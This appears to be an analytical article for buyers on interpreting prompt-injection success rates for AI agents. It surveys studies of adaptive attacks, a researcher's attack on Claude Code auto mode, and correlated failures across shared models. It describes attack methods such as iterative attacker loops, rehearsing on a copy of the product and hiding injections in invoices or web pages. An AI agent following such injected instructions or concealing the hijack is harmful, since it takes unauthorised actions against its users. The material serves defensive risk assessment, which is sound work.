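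According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognizes that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidance went further and told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini reject any universal limit of this kind. They say that what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

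### What evidence about the design can add

A buyer usually knows things about a product beyond its test results, and Bayesian statistics can use that knowledge. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing the buyer's beliefs before the test, and updates it with the results. A buyer with good reason to trust the design can therefore reach a stronger conclusion than the rule of three allows.

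Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who knows nothing in advance. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, this observer's probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. The same reasoning applies to attempts instead of hours. After 720 failed attempts, an observer who knows nothing else would expect even odds that at least one of the next 720 will succeed. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the new attacks are no harder to resist than the earlier ones.

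Prior knowledge works in this model much like extra clean testing. Someone who believes before the test that the rate is about one in a million is roughly like someone who has already seen a million clean attempts, so 720 real ones hardly change the estimate. The claim of one in a million then rests almost entirely on the design argument, so the buyer has to examine that argument.

One such argument comes from the developer's track record. Under Littlewood and Strigini's simplest model, if a method has worked in all of n earlier projects, the probability that it works in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After three successes, that is 80%. Even this figure depends on the new product resembling the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

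Anthropic makes a better design argument for auto mode, saying that an attack has to defeat both of its layers, the probes and the classifier, independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only 1% would pass both. If the same attacks fooled both layers, 10% would pass. Experiments with separately written versions of the same program support some caution about assuming independence. Littlewood and Strigini report that having several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independent failures would imply, partly because inputs that are difficult for one version tend to be difficult for the others.

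Evidence about the design can also count against a product. In the same announcement that includes Trajectory Labs' finding of no successful attacks, Anthropic reports that the auto mode classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks, down from 12% before improvements. This doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, because Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built the attacks to find the classifier's failures, and the classifier is only one layer of defense. But the 7% miss rate makes it hard to assume, before seeing the test result, that only one attack in a million succeeds.

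### The assumption behind every bound

All of these calculations assume that future attacks will come from the same pool as the tested ones. For ordinary software, this assumption is demanding but reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of real use, and add that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another.

The grader study by Ding and colleagues shows how much the failure rate depends on which cases are selected. Among 116 tasks in random order for which they had complete checks, cutting off the network broke the reference solution, the one known to be correct, in one. They also picked 11 tasks whose reference solutions changed an outside software component, which made trouble more likely, and cutting off the network broke 8 of those solutions. An attacker also looks for cases in which the product fails, so a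 bound from a random sample of attacks offers little protection.

The pool in the Trajectory Labs test consists of attacks developed against Opus 4.7 and then sent to newer models. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, so the test didn't include the safeguards in Anthropic's Chrome extension. The test may therefore understate protection for customers who use the extension and overstate it for customers who face a different kind of attack. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asks for more independent confirmation and describes a candidate attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a malicious tool. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this. If nothing like it was among the 72 scenarios, the clean result doesn't show whether it would succeed.

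### Why security resists proof

Herley (2016) argues more generally, in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, that "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse." No observation can prove a system secure because a buyer wants protection from attacks that have not happened yet. A year without a successful attack could mean that the system is secure or that nobody has found its flaw.

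So only some security claims can be refuted. A single attack that gets past a safeguard refutes the claim that the safeguard is sufficient. Before the test results came out, Anthropic's Cat Wu made a refutable claim about auto mode, saying that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (quoted by Willison). *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that a researcher published a working attack on auto mode less than three weeks after the announcement. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that each counterexample should lead to a more accurate security claim.

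The claim that a safeguard is necessary is harder to test. Refuting it would take a system that lacks the safeguard and is known to be secure, and nobody can identify such a system by observation. Herley reports using a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't show the password was safe. When a security vendor tells a buyer "you are not secure without our product", no test result could contradict the claim, so the buyer should be as wary of it as of a seller's report of zero successful attacks.

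Testing is still useful under Herley's argument, because a claim becomes testable when its author states what evidence would count against it. Unlike "Auto mode is secure," the claim "Fewer than 5% of scenarios like these will break within ten attempts" meets that standard, and the Trajectory Labs result supports it at the 95% level. The result is even stronger evidence against serious weakness. If one in five such scenarios were breakable, a test of 72 scenarios would find no successful attack only about once in ten million times.

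So a buyer can reasonably conclude that these three models, in auto mode, resist most attacks of the kind that Trajectory Labs transferred from Opus 4.7. The test doesn't show that the attack success rate is zero, or even below 1% of scenarios, since a product with a true rate of 1% would pass a 72-scenario test almost half the time. For evidence that the rate is below 1%, a buyer could ask the seller for about 300 scenarios with no successful attack, chosen to match the buyer's deployment and tested on the version the buyer would use.

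## What happens to a low rate when attackers adapt?

A low rate usually rises when attackers adapt, in some tests from below 1% to above 60%, and a buyer can't predict the size of the rise from the low rate alone. The statistical bounds on a clean test assume that future attacks come from the same pool as the tested ones. An adaptive attacker breaks that assumption by learning what the defence stops and revising the attack in response.

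Suppose testers send 1,000 different attacks to an agent and two of them work. The attack success rate is 0.2% per attempt. An attacker who learns which two work can stop sending the other 998, and if those two work reliably, nearly every further attempt will succeed. The 0.2% was a correct average across all 1,000 attacks, but it no longer describes the buyer's risk, even though the product hasn't changed, because the attacker now sends only the two that work.

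More generally, suppose that technique i makes up a share qᵢ of the test and succeeds with probability pᵢ. The published rate is the weighted average

rate = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

An adaptive attacker works toward the technique with the highest success rate p. The testers may never have tried that technique, in which case its share q is zero and it adds nothing to the published rate, however well it works. A larger static test makes the average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the maximum.

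*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a result from Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Within 150 attempts, a general adaptive attacker broke 40% of the scenarios, while an attacker that Google restricted to one family of techniques broke 64%. The general attacker had apparently missed the model's weakest point much of the time, so even an adaptive test can underestimate how often attacks succeed.

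### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) provides the best-known evidence, and also appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

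All the attacks repeated the same basic loop of proposing candidates, trying them, scoring the results and using the scores to write better ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. One used the internal workings of the model, one trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and one had a language model rewrite the most promising candidates. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to work.

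Two of the defences mark or repeat the trusted instructions to focus the model's attention on them. Against these, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of four filters that screen text for injections, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

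A defence called MELON was harder to attack when its design was secret, but most attacks still worked. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions in the two runs. Attackers who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, and those with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time.

These figures do not predict how a commercial product would perform. Two of the 12 defences deal with jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, and most are research prototypes, although one, Model Armor, is a Google product. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers generous resources, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. For example, the automated search used against the filters could see their confidence scores, which a seller can hide. But the results are strong evidence that a near-zero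 rate on a static test is a very poor guide to how a defence would perform against a determined attacker.

A buyer also can't assume that a seller's own adaptive test is thorough enough. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2020, researchers broke 13 image recognition defences whose designers had already tested them adaptively. Designers may not try hard enough to break their own work, so it matters who ran the attacks and for how long.

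### Attackers who know less

AutoDojo, which Ma and colleagues released in June 2026, gives the attacker much less information. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running or what the user will ask for, and learns only whether an attack succeeded. A language model then revises each attack over six rounds. This is closer to what an outsider with a modest budget could do.

The sharpest rise involved PIGuard. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the filter stopped every static attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. The rate was 56.3% on banking tasks, compared with 15.2% on workplace messaging and 8.6% on travel. In banking, the attacker usually needed only to change the details of an action the user's task already required, such as a transfer. Travel attacks often needed a chain of unrelated actions, which the agent tended to abandon partway.

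An attack's chance of success also depends on what the user asks for. A user might tell an agent to pay a particular landlord a particular sum, or to do whatever the landlord's email asks. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often with requests of the second kind, which name no action and let the content decide. People often want an agent for such requests because they don't want to spell out every step. A test with fully specified tasks will probably understate the risk for a company whose staff delegate freely.

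Newer models did much better with the same filter. Adapted attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. But static attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Haiku 4.5 without the filter, so the filter's perfect score against static attacks on that model is almost no evidence that it works.

PIGuard's published rate was 0% when the attacker replayed old attacks, 28% when the attacker revised them with little information, and 71% when the attacker could see the filter's score. The agents and test cases also differed, so the change in attacker doesn't explain the whole range. Still, a buyer who knew only the 0% would badly misjudge what the filter can do.

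### Attacks from real websites

Most of these tests start from attacks that researchers wrote, which might not resemble what criminals put online. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts mostly from injections that a working browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The paper, from Purdue University and the AI search company Perplexity, appeared in October 2026.

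The researchers tested seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks. The attacker tried the original injection first. If it failed, one language model reviewed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. After adaptation, the success rate ranged from 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95.41% for the open-weight model Kimi K2.

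These are scenario-level rates, so some of the rise may come from having 64 attempts instead of one. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 0.49% to 65.23%. If each attempt had an independent 0.49% chance of success, 64 attempts would succeed in only about 27% of scenarios, so revising the attacks probably made a large difference. Sonnet 5's rate rose from 2.05% to 30.66%, so it started higher than GPT-5.5's and ended lower. The same calculation predicts 73% for Sonnet 5, so for that model it can't separate the effect of revising attacks from the effect of making more attempts.

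*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers given the same number of tries. One made each try independently, while the other made them in sequence and learned from each failure. The second attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of tries. The test used direct attacks on a GPT-5-series model, but there's no obvious reason why learning from failure would help less with text hidden in a file.

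The goal of the attack also made a large difference. Adapted attacks that only tried to change Sonnet 5's answer worked on 40.57% of tasks, while those that tried to make it change something, such as a file or a message, worked on 7.90%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. The second figure in each pair is more relevant to a buyer mainly worried about unauthorised actions. These figures are much less alarming than the overall rates, but a risk owner who can't accept a single failure would probably still find 7.90% far too high.

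### What it costs to adapt

In October 2025, skilled people were still the most reliable attackers. Human participants in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. By July 2026, OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red was breaking far more scenarios in a copy of a public contest than people did. The tests were different, so these results don't measure a trend, but sellers can no longer count on a shortage of expert attackers.

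Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which it and a varied group of defending models learn by competing against each other. The training took a lot of computing power, roughly as much as OpenAI uses to refine one of its recent production models with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the company keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, so criminals can't simply rent it.

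The same project produced some of the best evidence that a developer can make adaptation harder. In the contest copy, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new OpenAI model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. The test did not include safeguards outside the model, which would probably have lowered the rate further. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that none of the human-written attacks from the contest had worked on GPT-5.6.

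GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks and tasks that the researchers had kept out of its training, including the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks. Its average resistance on these sets ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The researchers had picked many of these attacks because they were strong, so the figures aren't typical rates, but an attacker would pick strong attacks too.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a paper from Google DeepMind (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026), suggests that attackers may not need a specially trained model. The attackers were general-purpose models working in eight teams of two. They shared notes, could see each other's best attempts, and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, they had to make the target use a tool unrelated to the user's request.

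Three older Gemini models never succeeded in attacking Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within the full budget. A rate can therefore go out of date when someone releases a better model for attackers to use, even if the product hasn't changed. Buyers need to know when the test took place and which model did the attacking.

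Some features of this test probably make its rates higher than a customer would see. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's safety classifiers and the defences outside the model, which an outside attacker couldn't do. The attacker's goals were also mostly harmless, such as adding an entry to a health log, and a model might be more suspicious of a request to send money. But a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something harmful.

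Open-weight models are a more realistic choice for criminals, since anyone can run them without the developer's controls. Two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each broke only about 3% of the scenarios against Argon within 150 tries. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries against an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with all of Google's outside defences switched on.

Damianakis and Psounis showed that adapting an attack can take little computing time. Their tool, released publicly in November 2026, needs no training and writes its attacks with Qwen3.6-35B, a free open-weight model. When they used it to attack an agent running on that same model, revising a standard attack up to 600 times raised the share of scenarios broken from 10.4% to 68.2%. Each try took about 0.6 seconds of graphics processor time, so a scenario that used all 600 tries took about six minutes.

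The same tool achieved very little against Claude Haiku 5.5. The standard attack broke 4 of 97 scenarios, and adaptation raised that to 6. Two rival attackers trained beforehand each broke 5. This is good news for Anthropic's customers, although the attacking model was fairly weak and the researchers didn't try a stronger one.

The table lists some of these results. Each compares fixed and adapted attacks on the same system, but the units and number of attempts differ between studies.

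| Study | System attacked | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Qwen3.6-35B | 10.4% | 68.2% |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.1% | 6.2% |

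Where fixed attacks sometimes succeeded, adaptive attacks succeeded from 1.5 to more than 130 times as often. Because that range is so wide, a buyer can't estimate the adaptive success rate by multiplying the fixed one by a standard safety factor. The only way to learn the adaptive rate is for someone to attack the product adaptively.

### The auto mode sequel

In August 2026, after the Trajectory Labs result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked auto mode in Claude Code with Opus 5. Crosley reports that the attack worked in three of five runs, and that two versions of a second variant worked in three of five and four of five.

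That gives success rates of 60% to 80%, but Rehberger cautions that the samples are small and that these are not general attack success rates. Three successes in five runs are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% would be well above both upper bounds from the Trajectory Labs test, 0.42% and 4.1%.

The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs reused attacks built for an older model, while Rehberger looked for an attack that would work on this product. A buyer could reasonably conclude that auto mode stops most reused attacks and that at least one skilled person could get past it within weeks of the announcement.

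The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. That would be a poor answer if Anthropic had sold auto mode as a guarantee, but it makes sense for a best-effort filter, which is how buyers should treat auto mode.

### Which buyers face an adaptive attacker?

Anthropic calls the threat model in its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually know less about their target and risk detection each time they retry. Damianakis and Psounis make the same point about their tool, and say that their numbers are neither an estimate of the risk in real use nor an upper bound on what other attackers could achieve.

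The injections that Chen and colleagues took from live websites support this argument. In their original form, they succeeded on at most 4.00% of tasks, which suggests that most people planting them had not tuned them to these models. For a buyer whose agent meets only opportunistic attacks, the 4.00% figure may be a better guide than the 95.41%.

Monitoring can help a great deal when the attacker has to practise on the buyer's own system. Suppose the security team notices one failed attempt in 20 and acts on it. An attacker who needs 64 tries would have about a 4% chance of getting that far unnoticed. This assumes that each attempt is equally easy to spot and that somebody reads the alerts. Under those conditions, a rate that allows dozens of attempts with no risk of detection can be too pessimistic.

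The argument is much weaker for a standard product. An attacker can buy the same subscription as the victim, test attacks on their own account until one works, and send the victim only that one. The buyer's monitoring then gets one chance to catch the attack instead of 64. The seller might notice the tests, but the buyer can't control that.

In OpenAI's attack on Vendy, an office vending machine agent, GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation of it before attacking the live agent. Wallace and colleagues describe this as a test with incomplete knowledge of the underlying model and software, so the attacker didn't need an exact copy.

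Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that attacks tuned on small open-weight models did not work on GPT-5. But attacks tuned across a range of tasks did carry over to tasks not used in the tuning. An attacker may therefore need access to the model the buyer uses, but not to the buyer's files or a list of what its staff ask the agent to do.

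Buyers can thus take comfort from the permissive-test argument if they run an unusual agent, have little worth stealing and watch the agent closely. A small charity with a custom-built assistant for sorting public enquiries might be in this position. Attackers can't easily get a copy to practise on, and few would find the effort worthwhile. But obscurity is a fragile defence. Hofer and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the system works.

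A low attack success rate should not reassure a law firm or bank that uses a popular coding or browsing agent with its default settings. Such a buyer has a lot to lose, and anyone can practise attacks on the same product. Small customers are also at some risk, because an attacker who has found a working attack can send it to thousands of them with almost no extra effort.

A buyer who cannot accept a single successful attack should ask the seller for the result of an adaptive test on the current version, with the safeguards the buyer will have. The testers should be free to practise on the product for as long as they like, and should report how many tries they needed. Anthropic's computer use test of Opus 5, in which the attacker broke one of 14 scenarios, comes fairly close to this. That is a good score compared with the other results here, but the buyer still has to plan for the scenario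 that broke.

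## How does a small rate add up over many attempts?

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, and about a 98% chance in 400. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses these figures to show how much a result can depend on the number of attempts, even when the chance per attempt stays the same. In published tests, small rates usually add up more slowly than this because the successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. This clustering lowers the risk for most buyers but raises it for those whose work resembles the weak scenarios.

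### The compounding formula

As in the rule of three, n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When n × p is well below 1, it is close to the probability of at least one success. For example, ten attempts at 0.2% each give an attacker about a 2% chance. When n × p is larger, it no longer approximates that probability, but it is still the expected number of successes. In the earlier example of 1,500 malicious emails a year at 0.2% each, the buyer can expect an average of three hijackings a year and has a 95% chance of at least one.

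The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They treat at least one harmful output a day as certain. The expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

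The expected number of successful attacks is simpler to work out, because it adds up the same way whether or not the attempts are independent. A buyer who can't accept any successes needs the probability of at least one, which depends on how the successes are spread across the attempts.

Grading errors also add up. If an automatic grader wrongly marks 0.1% of failed attacks as successes, and its errors are independent, it has about an 18% chance of reporting at least one false success in 200 failed attempts. A single reported success in 200 attempts may therefore be a grading error, unless someone has checked it.

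### What the published results show

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives the rate both per attempt and over many attempts, so a buyer can test the formula against its figures. All the Claude results below are for models with extended thinking and without added safeguards.

| Test | Model | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
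| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.5% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Browsing | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| IPI benchmark | Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| IPI benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula's prediction is too high every time. The gap for Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark is small and depends on very few successes, so that row is weak evidence by itself. The computer use result is much clearer, because the formula predicted that about nine of the 14 scenarios would break and only one did.

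The most striking result is Opus 4.8's in coding, where 17 of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. If the success rate had been 7.03% in every scenario, each would have had less than a one in a million chance of doing so.

The formula fails because it assumes the same rate everywhere. If scenario i has its own rate pᵢ, the expected share of broken scenarios is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n across all scenarios. A scenario counts as broken after one success, so further successes there don't raise the share. Uneven rates therefore always give a lower expected share than an even rate with the same mean. If the attempts within each scenario are independent, the formula gives an upper limit on the average scenario's risk, but a particular buyer's risk can be higher.

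### A two-group example

Suppose a company's agent reads invoices from outside suppliers and also answers staff questions about their calendars. A tester builds 10 invoice scenarios and 90 calendar scenarios. Each attempt succeeds 5% of the time with invoices and 0.01% of the time with calendars. The published average would be

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.01% = 0.509%

This rate is close to Opus 5's rates in coding and computer use. The table shows the chance of at least one success as the number of attempts grows.

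| Attempts | Invoices | Calendars | Average over the test | Formula with the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.01% | 0.51% | 0.51% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.2% | 6.6% | 9.7% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 2.0% | 12% | 64% |

The test average doesn't describe either kind of work accurately. An accounts department that uses the agent only for invoices is about ten times as likely to have suffered a breach after 20 attempts as the average suggests. After 200 attempts, it has almost certainly suffered one, although 88% of the test scenarios would have held.

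A company that uses the agent for both tasks is not average either, because an attacker who knows about the weakness will put the attack in an invoice. The company's risk depends mostly on whether outsiders can send input to the weak task, and much less on how often staff use the agent for it.

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one computer use scenario, at a rate of 7.5%. At that rate, an attacker who tries nine times has a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once. Buyers should ask the seller what the task in that scenario was and how many attempts succeeded in each scenario.

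### Predicting results for larger numbers of attempts

Testers can't always make as many attempts as an attacker might, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from fewer. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) proposed an early method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They took 159 harmful requests and sent each to a chat model repeatedly with random changes, such as scrambled letters or odd capitals, until one version worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text. Within 100 variations it did so for 41% of them, and within 10,000 for 78%.

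The compounding formula would be badly wrong here. A 41% chance within 100 attempts implies a 99.5% chance within 1,000, yet even 10,000 attempts reached only 78%. Hughes and colleagues found that the results roughly followed a power law instead:

−log(success rate within N attempts) = a × N^(−b)

Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. A curve of this form drawn through Sonnet's two results gives an attack success rate of about 62% within 1,000 attempts and 88% within 100,000, so the rate keeps rising with more attempts, but more slowly.

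Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They found that each request taken separately follows the compounding formula, but some requests are easier to break than others. The easy ones break early, leaving a shrinking group with tiny success rates that can take thousands of attempts to break. The average follows a power law when enough requests have rates close to zero. Llama 3 8B had no such group because every request broke within the budget, and the success rate against it rose faster than a power law.

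Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the attack success rate after 7,200 or 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with high rates, and underestimates are more dangerous for a buyer than overestimates.

More recent work needs fewer attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the rates of individual requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. To extend a result from n attempts to a larger number N, they use

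rate within N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate within n) × (n/N)^α

Here α depends on how many requests have rates close to zero. If 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 80% should break within 1,000. In tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points.

By comparison, a simpler method that puts each request's observed rate into the compounding formula missed by 12.04 points. It treats a request that survived 100 attempts as one that will never break, which is the same mistake as reading a clean test as proof of a zero rate.

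The beta distribution doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried a version of the method on a different attack and found that some requests broke on nearly every attempt while many rarely or never did, and no single beta curve could describe both groups. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also disputes that success rates follow a clean power law. These forecasts are probably reasonable for several times as many attempts as the testers made, but much less reliable for thousands of times as many.

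All of this work concerns jailbreaks of chat models. The arithmetic applies equally to prompt injection, but the error figures may not. Feng and colleagues' method also requires the number of successes in each scenario, which Anthropic's card doesn't include.

### Predicting the worst input

A buyer may also worry about variety. An agent that reads a million different documents could meet one that is far more dangerous than anything in the test, even if nobody repeats an attack. When every input has its own rate, the chance of at least one failure becomes

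1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few inputs with the highest rates. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how high those rates will go in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful response. This probability can be above zero even if the model never gave a harmful response during the test. They take the ten highest probabilities and convert each to the score −log(−log p).

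Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of rare floods, suggests that these scores rise in a roughly straight line when plotted against query rarity on a logarithmic scale. The researchers can extend this line to estimate, from 1,000 test queries, the highest probability they would find among 100,000.

They tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the share rose to 86%. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

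This is impressive for a method that uses so little data, but it is too rough for a risk owner with a strict limit. If the forecast is one in 10,000, the true rate could easily be one in 1,000, and occasionally much worse.

In a direct follow-up from May 2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

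The method fails badly when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. In one experiment, users tried to make a model reveal a password, and specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A deployment set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one of these attacks, but a test set of 44 usually contained none, so the line fitted to the test set described only the ordinary attempts.

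Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to retrain the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. They tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it remains unproven for the much larger models that most buyers use.

Other methods make rare failures more common, then correct the estimate for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model to make it less safe, then sample its responses. If the altered model gives a particular harmful response 100 times as often as the original, they count each occurrence as one hundredth. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original directly. The method requires access to the model's internals, so for most commercial products only the developer could use it. They also found that harmless rewording of a query could change the probability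 of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours using only the model's responses. They keep the prompts that came closest to producing the unwanted behaviour, generate more like them, and repeat. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final group crosses the threshold for that behaviour, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long outputs. They caution that their figures apply to the prompts their method generates and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

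### Why these forecasts can miss an attacker

Attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them at random. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same pool, but they note that real adversaries may adapt. A trend line fitted to today's emails won't account for a new kind of email that an attacker writes tomorrow.

Test inputs can closely resemble the buyer's normal traffic and still miss the worst cases in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two pools of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures, yet have worst cases that differ by any amount once the deployment is large enough. For example, one malicious sender among a million ordinary ones barely changes the overall mix of mail but can send the most harmful message.

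Chen and colleagues tested browser attacks against GPT-5.5. At the original success rate, 64 independent attempts could have broken at most 27% of tasks, however unevenly the risk was spread, but revised injections broke 65.23%.

The compounding formula's estimate is too high for the average scenario when some scenarios are more vulnerable than others, and it can be much too low when attackers adapt. Buyers have no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

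### One payload, many buyers

Many companies use the same few models, often with the same default settings, so their failures may not be independent. Anthropic warns that a single injection in a public web page or shared document can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker having to choose a victim.

An injection that usually fails can still succeed when many agents read it. When Hughes and colleagues reran jailbreak prompts that had worked once, they got a harmful response about 20% of the time. If an injection on a supplier's web page worked at the same rate, and 50 employees' agents read that page, about ten would follow it. The chance that all 50 would resist is about one in 70,000.

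Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent, and each has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year. At one extreme, the independent case, a breach at one company doesn't change the chance of a breach at another. At the other extreme, the shared case, there is a 1% chance that someone publishes an injection that works against all of them.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach for any one company | 1% | 1% |
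| Expected number of breaches | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no company has a breach | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that 100 or more companies have one | effectively zero | 1% |

The average number of breaches is the same either way, but a bad year is much worse when failures share a cause. If failures are independent, about ten companies have a breach every year, and the seller has time to help each of them. If they share a cause, most years have no breaches, but then all 1,000 companies need the same security consultants and lawyers in the same week. This is an even bigger problem for an insurer that covers many of them.

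Real products fall between these extremes. Buyers' permissions and safeguards differ, and an injection reaches only the agents that read it. Using different models helps, but probably less than buyers might expect. Chen and colleagues attacked seven models separately and broke all seven on 284 of 1,024 tasks, or 27.73%. If the models' weaknesses had been unrelated, that figure would have been at most about 13%. About nine in ten of the tasks that broke Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven, also broke every other model.

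Those attacks were tailored to each model, so the result doesn't show that one injection would work on all seven. Dziemian and colleagues did find some evidence that attacks transfer, with strategies that worked across several model families and 21 of the 41 scenarios in their contest. They also published 95 attacks that succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen but failed against every closed model. A company that runs two different models would avoid some shared failures, but it shouldn't multiply the two failure rates as if they were unrelated.

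Sharing a product also helps customers, because one report to the seller can lead to a fix for all of them. But the fix may be slow, as it was with EchoLeak, and victims may not notice the attack in the meantime. In almost all of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it.

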